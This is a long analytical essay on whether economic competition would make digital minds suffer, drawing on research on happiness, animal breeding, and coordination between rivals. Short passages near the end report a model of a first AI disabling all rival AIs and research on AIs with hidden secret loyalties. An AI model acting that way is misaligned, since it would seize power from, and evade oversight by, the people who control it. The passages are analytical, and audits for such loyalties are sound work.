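In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining how we would feel in an em's place. Engineers could use the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery to adjust an em's hedonic tone, or how good or bad its experiences feel. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whatever mood brought the best return.

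Most people today say they are fairly happy, and Bostrom cites worldwide surveys that average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people function in most times, places and jobs, it might help ems too. But he considers this weak evidence, because the moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. People may also be cheerful partly to advertise themselves, since cheerfulness makes them look healthy, confident and well liked. In that case, people are happier than their work requires, and competition could remove the excess once nobody needed to advertise.

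Workers anxious to avoid mistakes might get more done than joyful ones, who might waste effort on flights of fancy. Bostrom imagines a worker running uphill on a treadmill whose next break, due in just over 49 years, will also be its death. He doesn't predict this, but says we don't know that it won't happen. He thinks "joyful eagerness" could just as well be the best state for most jobs, and ems could enjoy it in virtual palaces that cost almost nothing to run.

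The outcome also depends on how much more productive one mood is than the other. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal resources, and one gets 1% more out of its workers by making them miserable. If both reinvest everything and the kind group grows by 3% a period, the cruel group grows by 3.03%. It holds 57% of the total resources after 1,000 periods and 95% after 10,000. This would happen faster in an economy where workers earn only the cost of their hardware. The cruel group could bid up the price of hardware by nearly 1%, and the kind group would then lose money on every worker. If the two moods were equally productive, even a slight preference for happy workers would determine which mood prevailed.

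Pain and pleasure might also disappear. Bostrom suggests that a complex artificial agent could guide itself by an explicit ranking of outcomes, without feeling anything quite like either. It might still be aware of its work without liking or disliking it. The workers might also not be conscious at all, especially if designers moved further from the layout of the human brain. Bostrom can't tell which outcome competition would favour, so he recommends keeping some way to intervene if things go badly, and a way out for minds whose lives become worse than not existing.

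### Happiness as a measuring instrument

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) tries to explain why good feelings fade, using an economic model in which feelings help people choose between actions. For example, a person searching for fruit looks wherever she expects to end up happiest. Her choice and her luck determine how much fruit she finds, and that amount determines how happy she feels. Over many generations, selection favours whichever link between fruit and happiness leads people to find the most fruit.

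In this model, the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 to 1, and it can't distinguish two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Suppose that amount is 0.05, and happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces. The happiness expected from a place that yields 40 pieces and one that yields 60 differs by 0.02, so a forager can't tell which is better. If happiness instead reaches 1 at 100 pieces, the difference is 0.2, and she picks the better place.

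The range is most useful when the brain concentrates it on the outcomes she is likely to face. In the extreme case, happiness is a single step:

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V(y) = 0 if y < ŷ

Here y is the amount of fruit and ŷ is her reference point. As she gets better at telling options apart, the best reference point approaches the amount she can expect to find if she chooses as well as possible.

When her prospects change, the reference point has to move with them, because otherwise every option would feel equally good or equally bad. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker work out how it should move. If her own luck tends to persist and her neighbours face the same weather, the best reference point is

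ŷ = her last harvest + neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time

Say she found 50 pieces last time, and her neighbours' average has since risen from 60 to 70. Her reference point is now 60, so a harvest of 55 makes her unhappy even though it is better than her last one. If her neighbours then stay at 70, her next reference point is 55, because she has grown used to their success as well as her own.

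A mind like this would be equally happy on average at any level of wealth, so a fall to subsistence would not make it lastingly miserable. Rayo and Becker's model doesn't show how good or bad that average would feel, because its results don't depend on where the range of feelings begins and ends. A creature whose feelings ranged from agony to boredom would choose just as well as one whose feelings ranged from contentment to bliss.

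This model describes natural selection acting on hunter-gatherers, whose brains had limited range and precision. A software engineer designing a digital mind might not face those limits. Rayo and Becker note that if people could detect even the smallest differences in happiness, every happiness function that rises with output would lead to the same choices. A digital mind that could reliably distinguish happiness levels of 0.500001 and 0.500002 would therefore need neither large mood swings nor a reference point that keeps moving.

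### Suffering as an expense

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a different model to argue that animals probably suffer more than they enjoy. He treated feelings as something that costs an animal energy or other resources. Selection then favours the largest possible gap between how success and failure feel, for a given average cost. If animals that reproduce get enjoyment E, those that fail get suffering S, and there are n failures for every success, the problem is to

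maximize E(C_E) + S(C_S), subject to (C_E + nC_S)/(n + 1) = M

C_E and C_S are the costs of producing the two feelings, and M is the average cost that each animal can bear. The best division satisfies

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where the primes mark how much feeling a little extra spending would add. The more common failure is, the more expensive it becomes to make failure hurt, so each failing animal suffers less. Ng thought that the number of failures would more than make up for this, provided that pain and pleasure cost the same to produce and that each further unit of cost added less feeling than the last. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

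Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the argument. Its conditions don't guarantee the result, which also depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose enjoyment and suffering each equal the resources they use raised to a power *a*, and eight animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Power a | Enjoyment of one success, compared with the suffering of one failure | Totals across all animals |
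|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 times | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 8 times | Equal |
| 3/4 | 512 times | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but suffering is greater only in the first. Groff and Ng show that suffering must exceed enjoyment if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, which in this example means that a is below 1/2. They know of no clear evidence on whether this condition holds for animals, so they conclude that we can't tell from evolutionary theory alone whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

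They also consider a logarithmic function, partly because perception seems to work that way. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. If each feeling equals ln(αC + 1), where α measures how much feeling a unit of cost buys, the derivation by Groff and Ng implies that suffering is greater when

[(αM + 1)(n + 1)/2]^(n−1) > n^n

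With eight failures for each success, this requires αM to be above about 1.4. Creatures with the resources for more intense feelings are therefore more likely to suffer more than they enjoy. This would be worrying for large digital minds if their designers used feelings as rewards and punishments and each unit of feeling used up resources, but neither assumption has to be true.

Freitas-Groff (2019) notes in *How much do wild animals suffer*, a blog post about the correction, that many academic and popular writings on wild animals cite Ng's original 1995 paper for the claim that suffering dominates.

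The correction can also mislead people. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor, 2026) criticizes the idea that evolution tones down suffering when it is common and hard to avoid. That might be true of pain that teaches a lesson, but hunger has to keep an animal looking for food, and an animal that got used to it would stop looking. Most baby sea turtles die early, yet the survivors may need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years. Selection therefore preserves a strong sense of pain in all of them, including those that birds eat on the beach. Gloor adds that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. He quotes Groff as agreeing that such arguments deserve relatively little weight.

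The turtles have a close parallel in digital minds. If a firm tries a million versions of a worker and keeps one, the other 999,999 may share whatever capacity for pain made the chosen one careful. Hunger has a parallel too, since an owner may want a worker that never feels it has done enough. Gloor also argues that evolution can't start over, so animals keep badly designed parts that hurt them. Ems would inherit this problem from human brains, but an engineer who designed a mind from scratch could avoid it.

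### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

Ng's model assumes that selection favours feelings because they change behaviour. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers a designer who wants the feelings themselves. "Hedonium" would be hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" would do the same for pain. By default, Shulman expects a joule to produce equal amounts of pleasure and pain, because he sees no reason for a difference. This matters if somebody sets out to fill the universe with pleasure or pain, but it is much less relevant to workers, whose designer wants output and may not care what feelings come with it.

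Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain would be. He compares asking whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient to asking the same about fear and pride. One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences in feeling, but a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain used the same amount of energy, the hardware for pain might be easier to invent. The worst pain might also be more intense than the best pleasure, even if a joule could produce the same total amount of either.

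Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* gives a reason to think selection for output might make minds suffer. If people mostly act to satisfy needs and desires, there may be no state better than perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If that is right, a designer who wanted to give a mind strong signals would have a wider range of states to use below neutral than above it, though a mind that can detect small differences doesn't need strong signals.

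### Learners that are never satisfied

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to test whether dissatisfaction helps a learner. Their learners were simple programs that discovered by trial and error which actions brought reward. In the first experiments, each learner moved around a 7-by-7 grid with walls and a few squares to avoid. It scored 1 for each step on the food square and 0 for each step on an ordinary empty square.

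The learners didn't have to learn from this score directly. The experimenters could give them a different reward, made up of three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the real score, Q is the score the learner has come to expect from that action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the experimenters choose. The second part produces habituation, since a score counts for less once the learner expects it. The third part compares each score with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues searched many combinations of weights and aspiration levels for those that gave the highest total r over a lifetime, their measure of performance. Their measure of "happiness" was f, the reward the learner received after each action.

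The table gives the average total score of the best learners of each kind.

| Task on the small grid | Real score only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the food and stay there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Start again from a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Find the food again each time it moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

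Comparison helped because it made empty squares unpleasant. A learner that aspires to 0.95 gets −0.95 on an empty square, so it soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. One that learns only from the real score rates all ordinary empty squares at zero and wanders until it happens to find the food. It is also too slow to leave places that used to be good. In a smaller example, it came to value the food square at 100 and stayed long after the food had moved. The comparing learner valued the same square at only 5, so it soon left.

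The best performers were usually somewhat unhappy. Aspirations that were too low made learners happy but unproductive. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square feels like a small success, so the learner would probably never find the food. Learners also became unproductive when their aspirations were too high, and this made them unhappy as well. On a larger grid, some comparing learners began to avoid the food because eating sent them back to squares they had come to dislike.

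In another task, the learners chose among ten options whose payoffs kept changing. The best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. It earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for learning from the real score alone, but the learner's happiness kept falling. When the ten options were nearly identical and their payoffs didn't change, comparison made learners less happy without improving their scores.

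These results are the clearest demonstration of how selection for output could produce dissatisfaction, because the experimenters chose the learners by performance alone and got unhappy ones. But "happiness" here is only a number in a simple program, and Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition blurs the difference between liking and wanting. They also warn against assuming that the results apply to the real world.

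The learners were also bad at exploring, and dissatisfaction is only one way to fix that. In a task with ten options and fixed payoffs, the learner that used the real score earned 4,384 points, and the best comparing learner earned 4,796. A standard method that gives extra credit to options it has little data on earned 4,876 without any aspiration level. Comparing learners beat this method when the payoffs changed halfway through, but the method wasn't designed for changing payoffs. A competent engineer might therefore get the benefits of restlessness without making anything dissatisfied.

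### What breeding has done to chickens

Farm animals give better evidence about feelings than simulations do, because they can probably suffer and people have bred them for output for generations. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers limit the damage by dimming the lights and trimming beaks. The trimming causes pain to billions of birds a year.

In 1982, the geneticist William Muir started an experiment to breed hens that could live together. He housed each family of hens, all with the same father, in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine birds (*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*). Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among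 unselected hens that lived alone. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney 2014) reports that egg output rose from 91 to 237 per hen over the same experiment.

Those egg figures are totals divided by the number of hens that started the year, including those that died. If the deaths were spread evenly over the year, better survival alone would have raised output from 91 eggs per hen to only about 132. The remaining increase suggests that the surviving hens also laid far more.

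A later trial compared this line with hens that a commercial breeder had continued to select for about 20 years, mostly by how well each bird did when caged alone. Unselected descendants of the original stock served as a control. The researchers put hens from all three lines in cages of twelve, with full light and untrimmed beaks.

| Line | What breeders selected | Mortality by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
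| Commercial | Birds that laid well alone | 89% |
| Control | Nothing | 54% |
| Group-selected | Families that did well together | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most when they lived alone, but the group-selected hens laid the most when they lived together. Both breeding programmes aimed at higher output, but commercial breeding made the birds' lives much worse and group selection made them much better.

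Whether breeding for egg output favors pecking depends on the unit of selection. Suppose that a hen who pecks her eight cage-mates gets more food and lays three extra eggs, while each of them lays one fewer. She lays four more eggs than each of them, so a breeder who picks the best individuals picks her. If all nine hens peck, each gains three eggs and loses eight. A breeder who picks whole cages would reject this cage, because every hen in it lays five fewer eggs than she would in a peaceful one. A breeder who tests each hen in her own cage never sees the damage, so pecking can spread if high-output hens tend to peck more.

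Muir's group also tested a milder method on quail. They selected individual birds by weight at 43 days but raised some with half-siblings and others with unrelated birds. Selection increased weight at least ten times as much in the family groups as in the unrelated groups, where it had no clear effect. Mortality was 6.6% in the family groups and 8.5% in the others. Because relatives share genes, a bird that harmed its relatives lowered the chance of selection for birds likely to carry the genes behind its behaviour.

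*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, the paper on the quail, explains that selection between groups works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few members move between groups, and failing groups die out completely. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature to explain much cooperation. Copied minds could meet some of them much more easily. Members of an em clan would be more closely related than siblings, and a firm that went bankrupt might delete its whole workforce. Selection between clans could then remove a lot of cruelty within them, at least where the cruelty reduced output.

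Selection for output would do nothing about suffering that increased output or left it unchanged. Muir's gentler hens still lived in cages, where birds often have little room to nest or bathe in dust. They had better feathers, changes in stress physiology and lower mortality in hot weather, which suggest they coped better with their conditions. Coping well probably means less distress, but a worker can stay productive for a long time while feeling terrible.

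Chickens bred for meat, known as broilers, show how breeding that causes suffering can be profitable. They now grow several times as fast as the chickens of the 1950s, and many develop leg problems that make walking difficult. Farmers usually slaughter them within a couple of months, so legs that would fail later cost them nothing. Suppose a new strain produces 10% more meat but makes an extra 5% of the birds lame, and each lame bird yields a fifth less meat. The flock still produces 8.9% more than before, so a farmer who counts only meat will choose it. Muir and colleagues list leg health and bone strength among the traits that newer genetic methods could improve. Farmers have a reason to use the methods for this purpose if lameness becomes expensive, customers demand it, or the law requires it.

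Farm breeding resembles an economy where investors decide which minds to copy. Chickens don't choose their mates or compete for customers, and their welfare affects how many are bred only if it changes their output or their owners care about it. The owners compete with one another, so one who gives up output for the birds' sake risks losing business. The resemblance is weaker for ems who can refuse to work, and weaker still for Hanson's colonists in space, because they have no owner who could choose to select whole groups rather than individuals.

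An owner's control can help or harm. Muir's experiment suggests that owners can remove a wasteful form of cruelty in a few generations if they measure the right thing. The commercial breeder measured the wrong thing for 20 years, and farmers could hide much of the damage by trimming beaks. Governments can also intervene, as the European Union did when it banned the most basic cages from 2012. But an owner who profits from an animal's pain has no commercial reason to look for a gentler method.

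### Could a signal work without hurting?

A designer might avoid the problem by giving a mind only degrees of happiness, so that damage would make it feel slightly less happy instead of causing pain. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik discusses whether such "gradients of bliss" could motivate artificial minds, and says he remains very confused about why animals have both pleasure and pain. Even if gradients of bliss work in theory, he doubts that our robot descendants would care enough to use them.

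Rayo and Becker's model supports the idea, since the quality of their fruit-gatherer's choices doesn't depend on whether her worst feeling is agony or mild contentment. The learning rule that Dubey and colleagues used gives more precise support. Take a learner with a fixed aspiration level ρ that values a reward one step later at γ times its present worth. Remove the aspiration level, and raise all its starting estimates by

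ρ/(1 − γ)

The new learner makes the same choices as the old one. With ρ at 0.95 and γ at 0.99, its estimates start 95 points higher. It receives 0 on every empty square, where the old learner received −0.95, and 1 at the food. For a fixed aspiration level, aspirations are equivalent to starting estimates that are high enough, although Dubey and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that aspirations don't reduce to high starting estimates.

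Whether the new learner would be any happier depends on which part of the process feels bad. It first expects 95 from an empty square. After one visit, it has received 0 and still expects 95 from the next square, which is worth 0.99 × 95 = 94.05 after discounting. It is therefore disappointed by 0.95, the same amount as the old learner. The change removes suffering without any loss if suffering comes from negative rewards, but removes none if it comes from disappointment.

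In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave volunteers a task in which they had to learn how likely rewards were, and the size of a reward was unrelated to its likelihood. The volunteers' happiness from moment to moment depended on whether rewards came more or less often than they expected, not on the size of the rewards. A mind built on similar principles would feel bad whenever things went worse than it expected, however large the rewards its designer gave it. It could still have a pleasant life overall if its normal state felt good enough to outweigh mild disappointments.

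Besides teaching, pain interrupts whatever an animal is doing and is hard to ignore. People born without it often injure themselves badly, which shows that people need some signal of damage, but not that the signal has to hurt. Software could give an alarm absolute priority over other tasks without making it unpleasant. An em might be harder to change, because the human brain may use the same circuits to feel pain and to respond to it.

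If a painless design worked as well as a painful one, a single developer could invent it and everyone else could copy it for almost nothing. Owners with even a slight preference for happy workers would then adopt it, provided they could tell which design was painless. Two workers that make the same choices and produce the same output look identical to an employer, and nobody yet has a reliable test for which of them is suffering.

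## Could anything less than a single authority be enough?

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could stop competition from deciding the future, but by his definition a lasting network of treaties could count as a singleton. Assadi names three arrangements that could work. A world government could ban practices that give their users a competitive edge. Independent powers could agree to give up those practices, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. Finally, technology or geography could make resources much easier to hold than to seize, a strong defensive advantage that would let a community live as it liked without fear of conquest. If none of the three exists, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could escape an "evolutionary future", which competition shapes into something almost no one would have chosen.

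### A change that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people per area of land than foraging does, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the foragers may be healthier, but the farmers have ten times as many fighters. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker. Assadi disagrees with the writer Jared Diamond, who called this the worst mistake in human history. Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake because nobody was in a position to choose, since a band that kept foraging couldn't make its neighbours do the same.

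Some foragers on remote islands escaped this pressure because the sea gave them a defensive advantage, which lasted only until ships improved. Before then, farmers couldn't reach places such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, so the islanders kept foraging after farming had replaced it almost everywhere else.

Competition seems weaker today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably slow their growth. Assadi suggests that technology now changes too fast for the institutions best suited to any one stage of it to become dominant through selection. An institution that gives its users only slightly faster growth needs hundreds of generations to take over, and the conditions that favour it rarely last that long. If technology stops improving, such institutions will have enough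 time to take over.

### One government

Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition, under which a government successfully claims the sole right to use force. Today's global institutions are far from meeting that definition. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it can't send an army.

A world government could form by consent, conquest or a mixture of the two. Conquest might not take long if growth became very uneven. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% as it industrialized. If a country that had 15% grew by 10% a year while the rest of the world grew by 2%, it would have 95% after 62 years. Even then, it might not be able to conquer everyone else, because nuclear weapons give weak countries a great deal of protection. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South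 Korea's, but it has much more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a faster route, in which the first powerful AI tries to disable every later one. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three and the lag is 15 days, the defence is ready after 18 days and both AIs survive. With a lag of 60 days, the attack comes first.

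Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several such AIs. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single ruler would probably be hostile, while a large population would almost certainly include some allies for humanity. This is a reasonable argument about human survival if the AIs don't fight constantly, but it is less reassuring about suffering. Suppose that every AI without human values would fill its territory with miserable minds. The chance of avoiding any such territory would fall from 10% with a single ruler to almost zero with twenty independent ones, even though the expected amount of suffering might be the same.

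A world government would also have to last. One that ruled for a million years would cover only 0.1% of the roughly one billion years the Earth will remain habitable.

### Agreements between rivals

People often manage shared resources without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was relatively easy because anyone who found another boat in his spot knew at once that somebody had cheated. Rivals who hide weapons or live light-years apart are much harder to monitor.

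Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to describe two reasons why even rational rivals may fail to agree. One is private information. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both know the stronger country would win 60% of the time, war is worth 50 to it and 30 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the stronger country has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 90%, it won't accept less than 80, while its rival still won't offer more than 70. Revealing the weapon could solve the problem, but it might show the rival how to defeat it.

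The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose there is no secret weapon, but taking 60% of the territory would raise the stronger country's chance of winning a later war to 80%. War would then be worth only 10 to the weaker country, so the stronger one could demand nearly everything. The weaker country can foresee this, so it does better to fight now, when war is still worth 30. A promise not to make new demands would help only if something forced the stronger country to keep it.

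Escrow is one possible remedy. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. To deter cheating, the deposit has to satisfy

deposit × chance of detection ≥ gain from cheating

A country that would gain 10 by cheating needs to deposit 20 if the chance of detection is 50%, but 200 if the chance is 5%. Somebody also has to hold the money beyond the reach of every party. Decentralized cryptographic services can do this, though their main users so far are criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Escrow seems much less suited to a race for space, because a colony that could gain a galaxy by cheating would have to deposit something worth at least a galaxy.

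With better verification, smaller deposits would be enough and private information would be less of a problem. For example, the United States might want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the proof could help an enemy find its missiles. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help with problems like this. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show that they meant what they said. Assadi warns that technology might improve deception just as much.

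Rivals might also build "treaty bots", jointly designed machines that enforce an agreement. The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows how one side could sabotage such a machine. In 2015, the contest worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object and compare the result with that of a trusted one. To protect military secrets, a program would output only "yes" or "no", depending on whether the object was similar enough to count as a nuclear weapon. Contestants had to write a program that looked legitimate to expert readers but output "yes" for fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

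This is good evidence that having both sides read the code isn't enough. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does might have blocked the winning trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had agreed to prove. Advanced AIs might also find it hard to trust one another. They could show each other their code, but if they resemble today's machine-learning systems, that code may be about as hard to interpret as a human brain.

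Assadi also considers whether people might come to disagree less. Better evidence could settle disputes that are really about facts, and careful moral reflection could lead people to similar values. Greater wealth might help too, because people who have plenty gain less from taking more and have more to lose in a fight. But Malthusian growth would remove that wealth, and competition could select for agents that keep wanting more however much they have. It therefore makes sense to seek agreements early, while people are still prosperous, rather than rely on prosperity to produce them later.

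Even a successful agreement protects only those whose interests some party represents. Alanya's rules protected the fishers' catches, not the fish.

### Distance as a defence

Space might one day protect communities as the sea protected the Andaman islanders. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and whoever holds one group will be safe from the others. Shulman's plan to race first and create welfare later depends on reaching a safe period like this. Rivals within the same group could still reach each other, because gravity holds the group together.

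Long before then, ordinary interstellar distances might be enough. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković argues that an invading force would face long delays and a "logistic nightmare", while the defenders could scout, supply and concentrate their forces far more easily. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy everything of value except the star, leaving the invaders little to plunder. And even if settlers had claimed 99% of the stars in our galaxy, billions would remain undefended. This last argument is the weakest for a Malthusian future, in which settlers keep expanding until no free stars are left.

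Carlsmith says people often tell him, with a confidence that surprises him, that war in space favours defence. If they are wrong, anyone living near Locusts would have to keep up in an arms race that the Locusts had no wish to end. The most productive structures in space might also be too large to dodge an attack, so a community might have to give up some of its output to be safe.

Distance also doesn't protect neighbours around the same star. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the owner of a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the sun, would have more power than Earth's whole economy and would control the long-term future. If so, one group could win everything before interstellar distance could protect its rivals.

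In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone expects offence to beat defence between stars as well. Today's countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone thinks that no defence will stop the most advanced weapons, of which vacuum decay is the clearest example, and that somebody will eventually use one. If each of a million star systems had a one in a billion chance per year of triggering such a disaster, there would be a 95% chance of at least one within 3,000 years.

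The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that such a weapon is possible and that the yearly risk never falls. Stone gives vacuum decay only a 50% chance of being physically possible. One reply to Stone is that most of the proposed disasters either allow a defence or depend on doubtful physics.

### Torres and Ćirković on war between the stars

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lists Phil Torres among several writers who think that settling space would create a serious suffering risk. In a 2018 Nautilus article for general readers, Torres argued that settlers would become many species with little in common as they adapted to different worlds and redesigned their bodies and minds. Some might doubt that others could even feel pain. Without trust, each would see its neighbours' defences as preparations for attack and arm itself in response, even if they all wanted peace.

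On Earth, people escape this trap by accepting a government that can punish violence. Torres argues that distance makes this impossible in space. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would need about 82 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. A police force that took a century to respond would arrive too late to protect a victim. Delays between galaxies would be far longer, since the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away.

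Torres thinks deterrence would fail too. With perhaps billions of species within range, a victim might never learn who had attacked it, so it couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate. New weapons might also destroy it before it could respond. A peaceful species might then strike first, out of fear of what a neighbour could do later.

Ćirković replies that this argument treats very different distances alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Those to nearby stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of thousands or millions of years would have some of the effects that Torres fears. He also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take all the energy in more than 3,000 suns and at least tens of millions of years,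 giving the victims plenty of time to prepare.

Ćirković is less convincing when he says that minds no longer subject to biology would leave aggression behind. Selection doesn't depend on biology, and he relies on selection elsewhere in the same paper, when he argues that an agent devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. By the same reasoning, selection could favour aggressive agents wherever aggression won territory.

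Distance hinders armies as well as police, which is a good reason to doubt Torres's picture of constant war. But it protects better against conquest than against destruction, because governing requires responding repeatedly, while a weapon has to arrive only once. Distance also makes it harder to rescue anyone suffering under a faraway ruler.

Ćirković's moral objection is that diversity will grow on Earth whether or not anyone settles space, and enemies on the same planet can reach each other far more easily. If diversity is dangerous enough to justify staying on Earth, it would also seem to justify suppressing freedom there, which he thinks might cause more suffering than the diversity would. This is a strong objection to banning all divergence, but a weaker one to a narrow rule against tormenting minds.

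### Holding one set of rules across space

If Torres is right about delays, no government could run a galaxy from a single capital. One authority could still keep control if its local agents enforced the same rules without waiting for orders, as the AI on every probe would in Forethought's plan. Stone lists what such a system would need to do.

- It would have to spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
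- Nobody could overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
- It would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to astronomical suffering.
- It would have to be able to observe any activity that might lead to one.
- It would need the power to stop that activity.
- It would have to identify new alien civilizations and either work with them or become part of them.

Stone says the middle three requirements amount to a description of God, and proposes a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved the problem. A slow early mission might not ruin the plan, since faster ships could probably catch up with it later.

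Because the local agents couldn't consult one another, the arrangement would depend on their values staying the same. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make such stability possible. An institution could store its aims as complete minds, which, unlike a written constitution, could judge new cases. Error correction would protect the data, as on Shulman's probes, and copies in many places would guard against local accidents.

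Perfect copies could still change as they learned. The institution could restart its AIs from a tested state, as Shulman's superorganisms would. It could also use copies that had learned less to check those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original, brief each differently and take a majority vote. If each of nine judges had a 10% chance of error and they erred independently, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions. But if a single persuasive argument would mislead them all, more judges wouldn't help. A very cautious institution could avoid such arguments by stopping all progress in philosophy.

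To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of failure could be only about one in 100,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues think that lasting even a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside aliens, but they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. Their case is strongest for a society willing to stagnate on Earth, and weaker for one that has to keep adapting to new worlds.

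An institution that preserves its values perfectly can still lose to a faster-growing rival, so preserving values isn't a fourth way to escape competition. The argument that an institution could last millions of years assumes that it has the support of most of the world's economic and military power. Without that support, it would need a defensive advantage or values that don't slow it down. Copying values faithfully would therefore help a world government last and a well-defended community stay decent, but it wouldn't create either.

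It could also preserve cruelty. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the danger of a small group using AI to seize power and create a totalitarian regime. It cites 2025 research on AIs with secret loyalties and recommends audits to find such loyalties. This matters for any plan to send out AI enforcers, because every copy would inherit a hidden loyalty in the original. Finnveden and colleagues add that the AIs might be able to suffer, and that some of the testing and resetting would be seriously unethical if anyone did it to human minds.

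### Meeting aliens

In a comment that Assadi reports, Finnveden points out that the problem returns each time civilizations from different planets meet. A world government or treaty formed on Earth would then face a rival that had never joined it. Of the three conditions, only a strong defensive advantage would work as well against other civilizations as against rivals on Earth.

Ćirković argues against staying on Earth because another species may then settle space and fill it with its own values. If Torres is right that settling space leads to war, Earth would be an easy target for those settlers. Ćirković adds that people who worry about suffering should be especially opposed to leaving space to aliens, because there is no guarantee that aliens would cause less of it than humans. But aliens might not cause more either, so the argument gives such people a reason to expand only if they expect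 our descendants to be kinder than the aliens who would take their place.

How much an agreement would weaken its members against aliens depends on what it restricts. A ban on settlement would leave them at the disadvantage Hanson fears, but a rule against creating miserable minds might weaken them very little, unless such minds were much more productive than any alternative.

### Putting a number on it

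Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose the chance that no world government forms is 0.7. If none forms, the chance that coordination also fails is 0.6. If both fail, the chance that there is no strong defensive advantage is 0.5. Then

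0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

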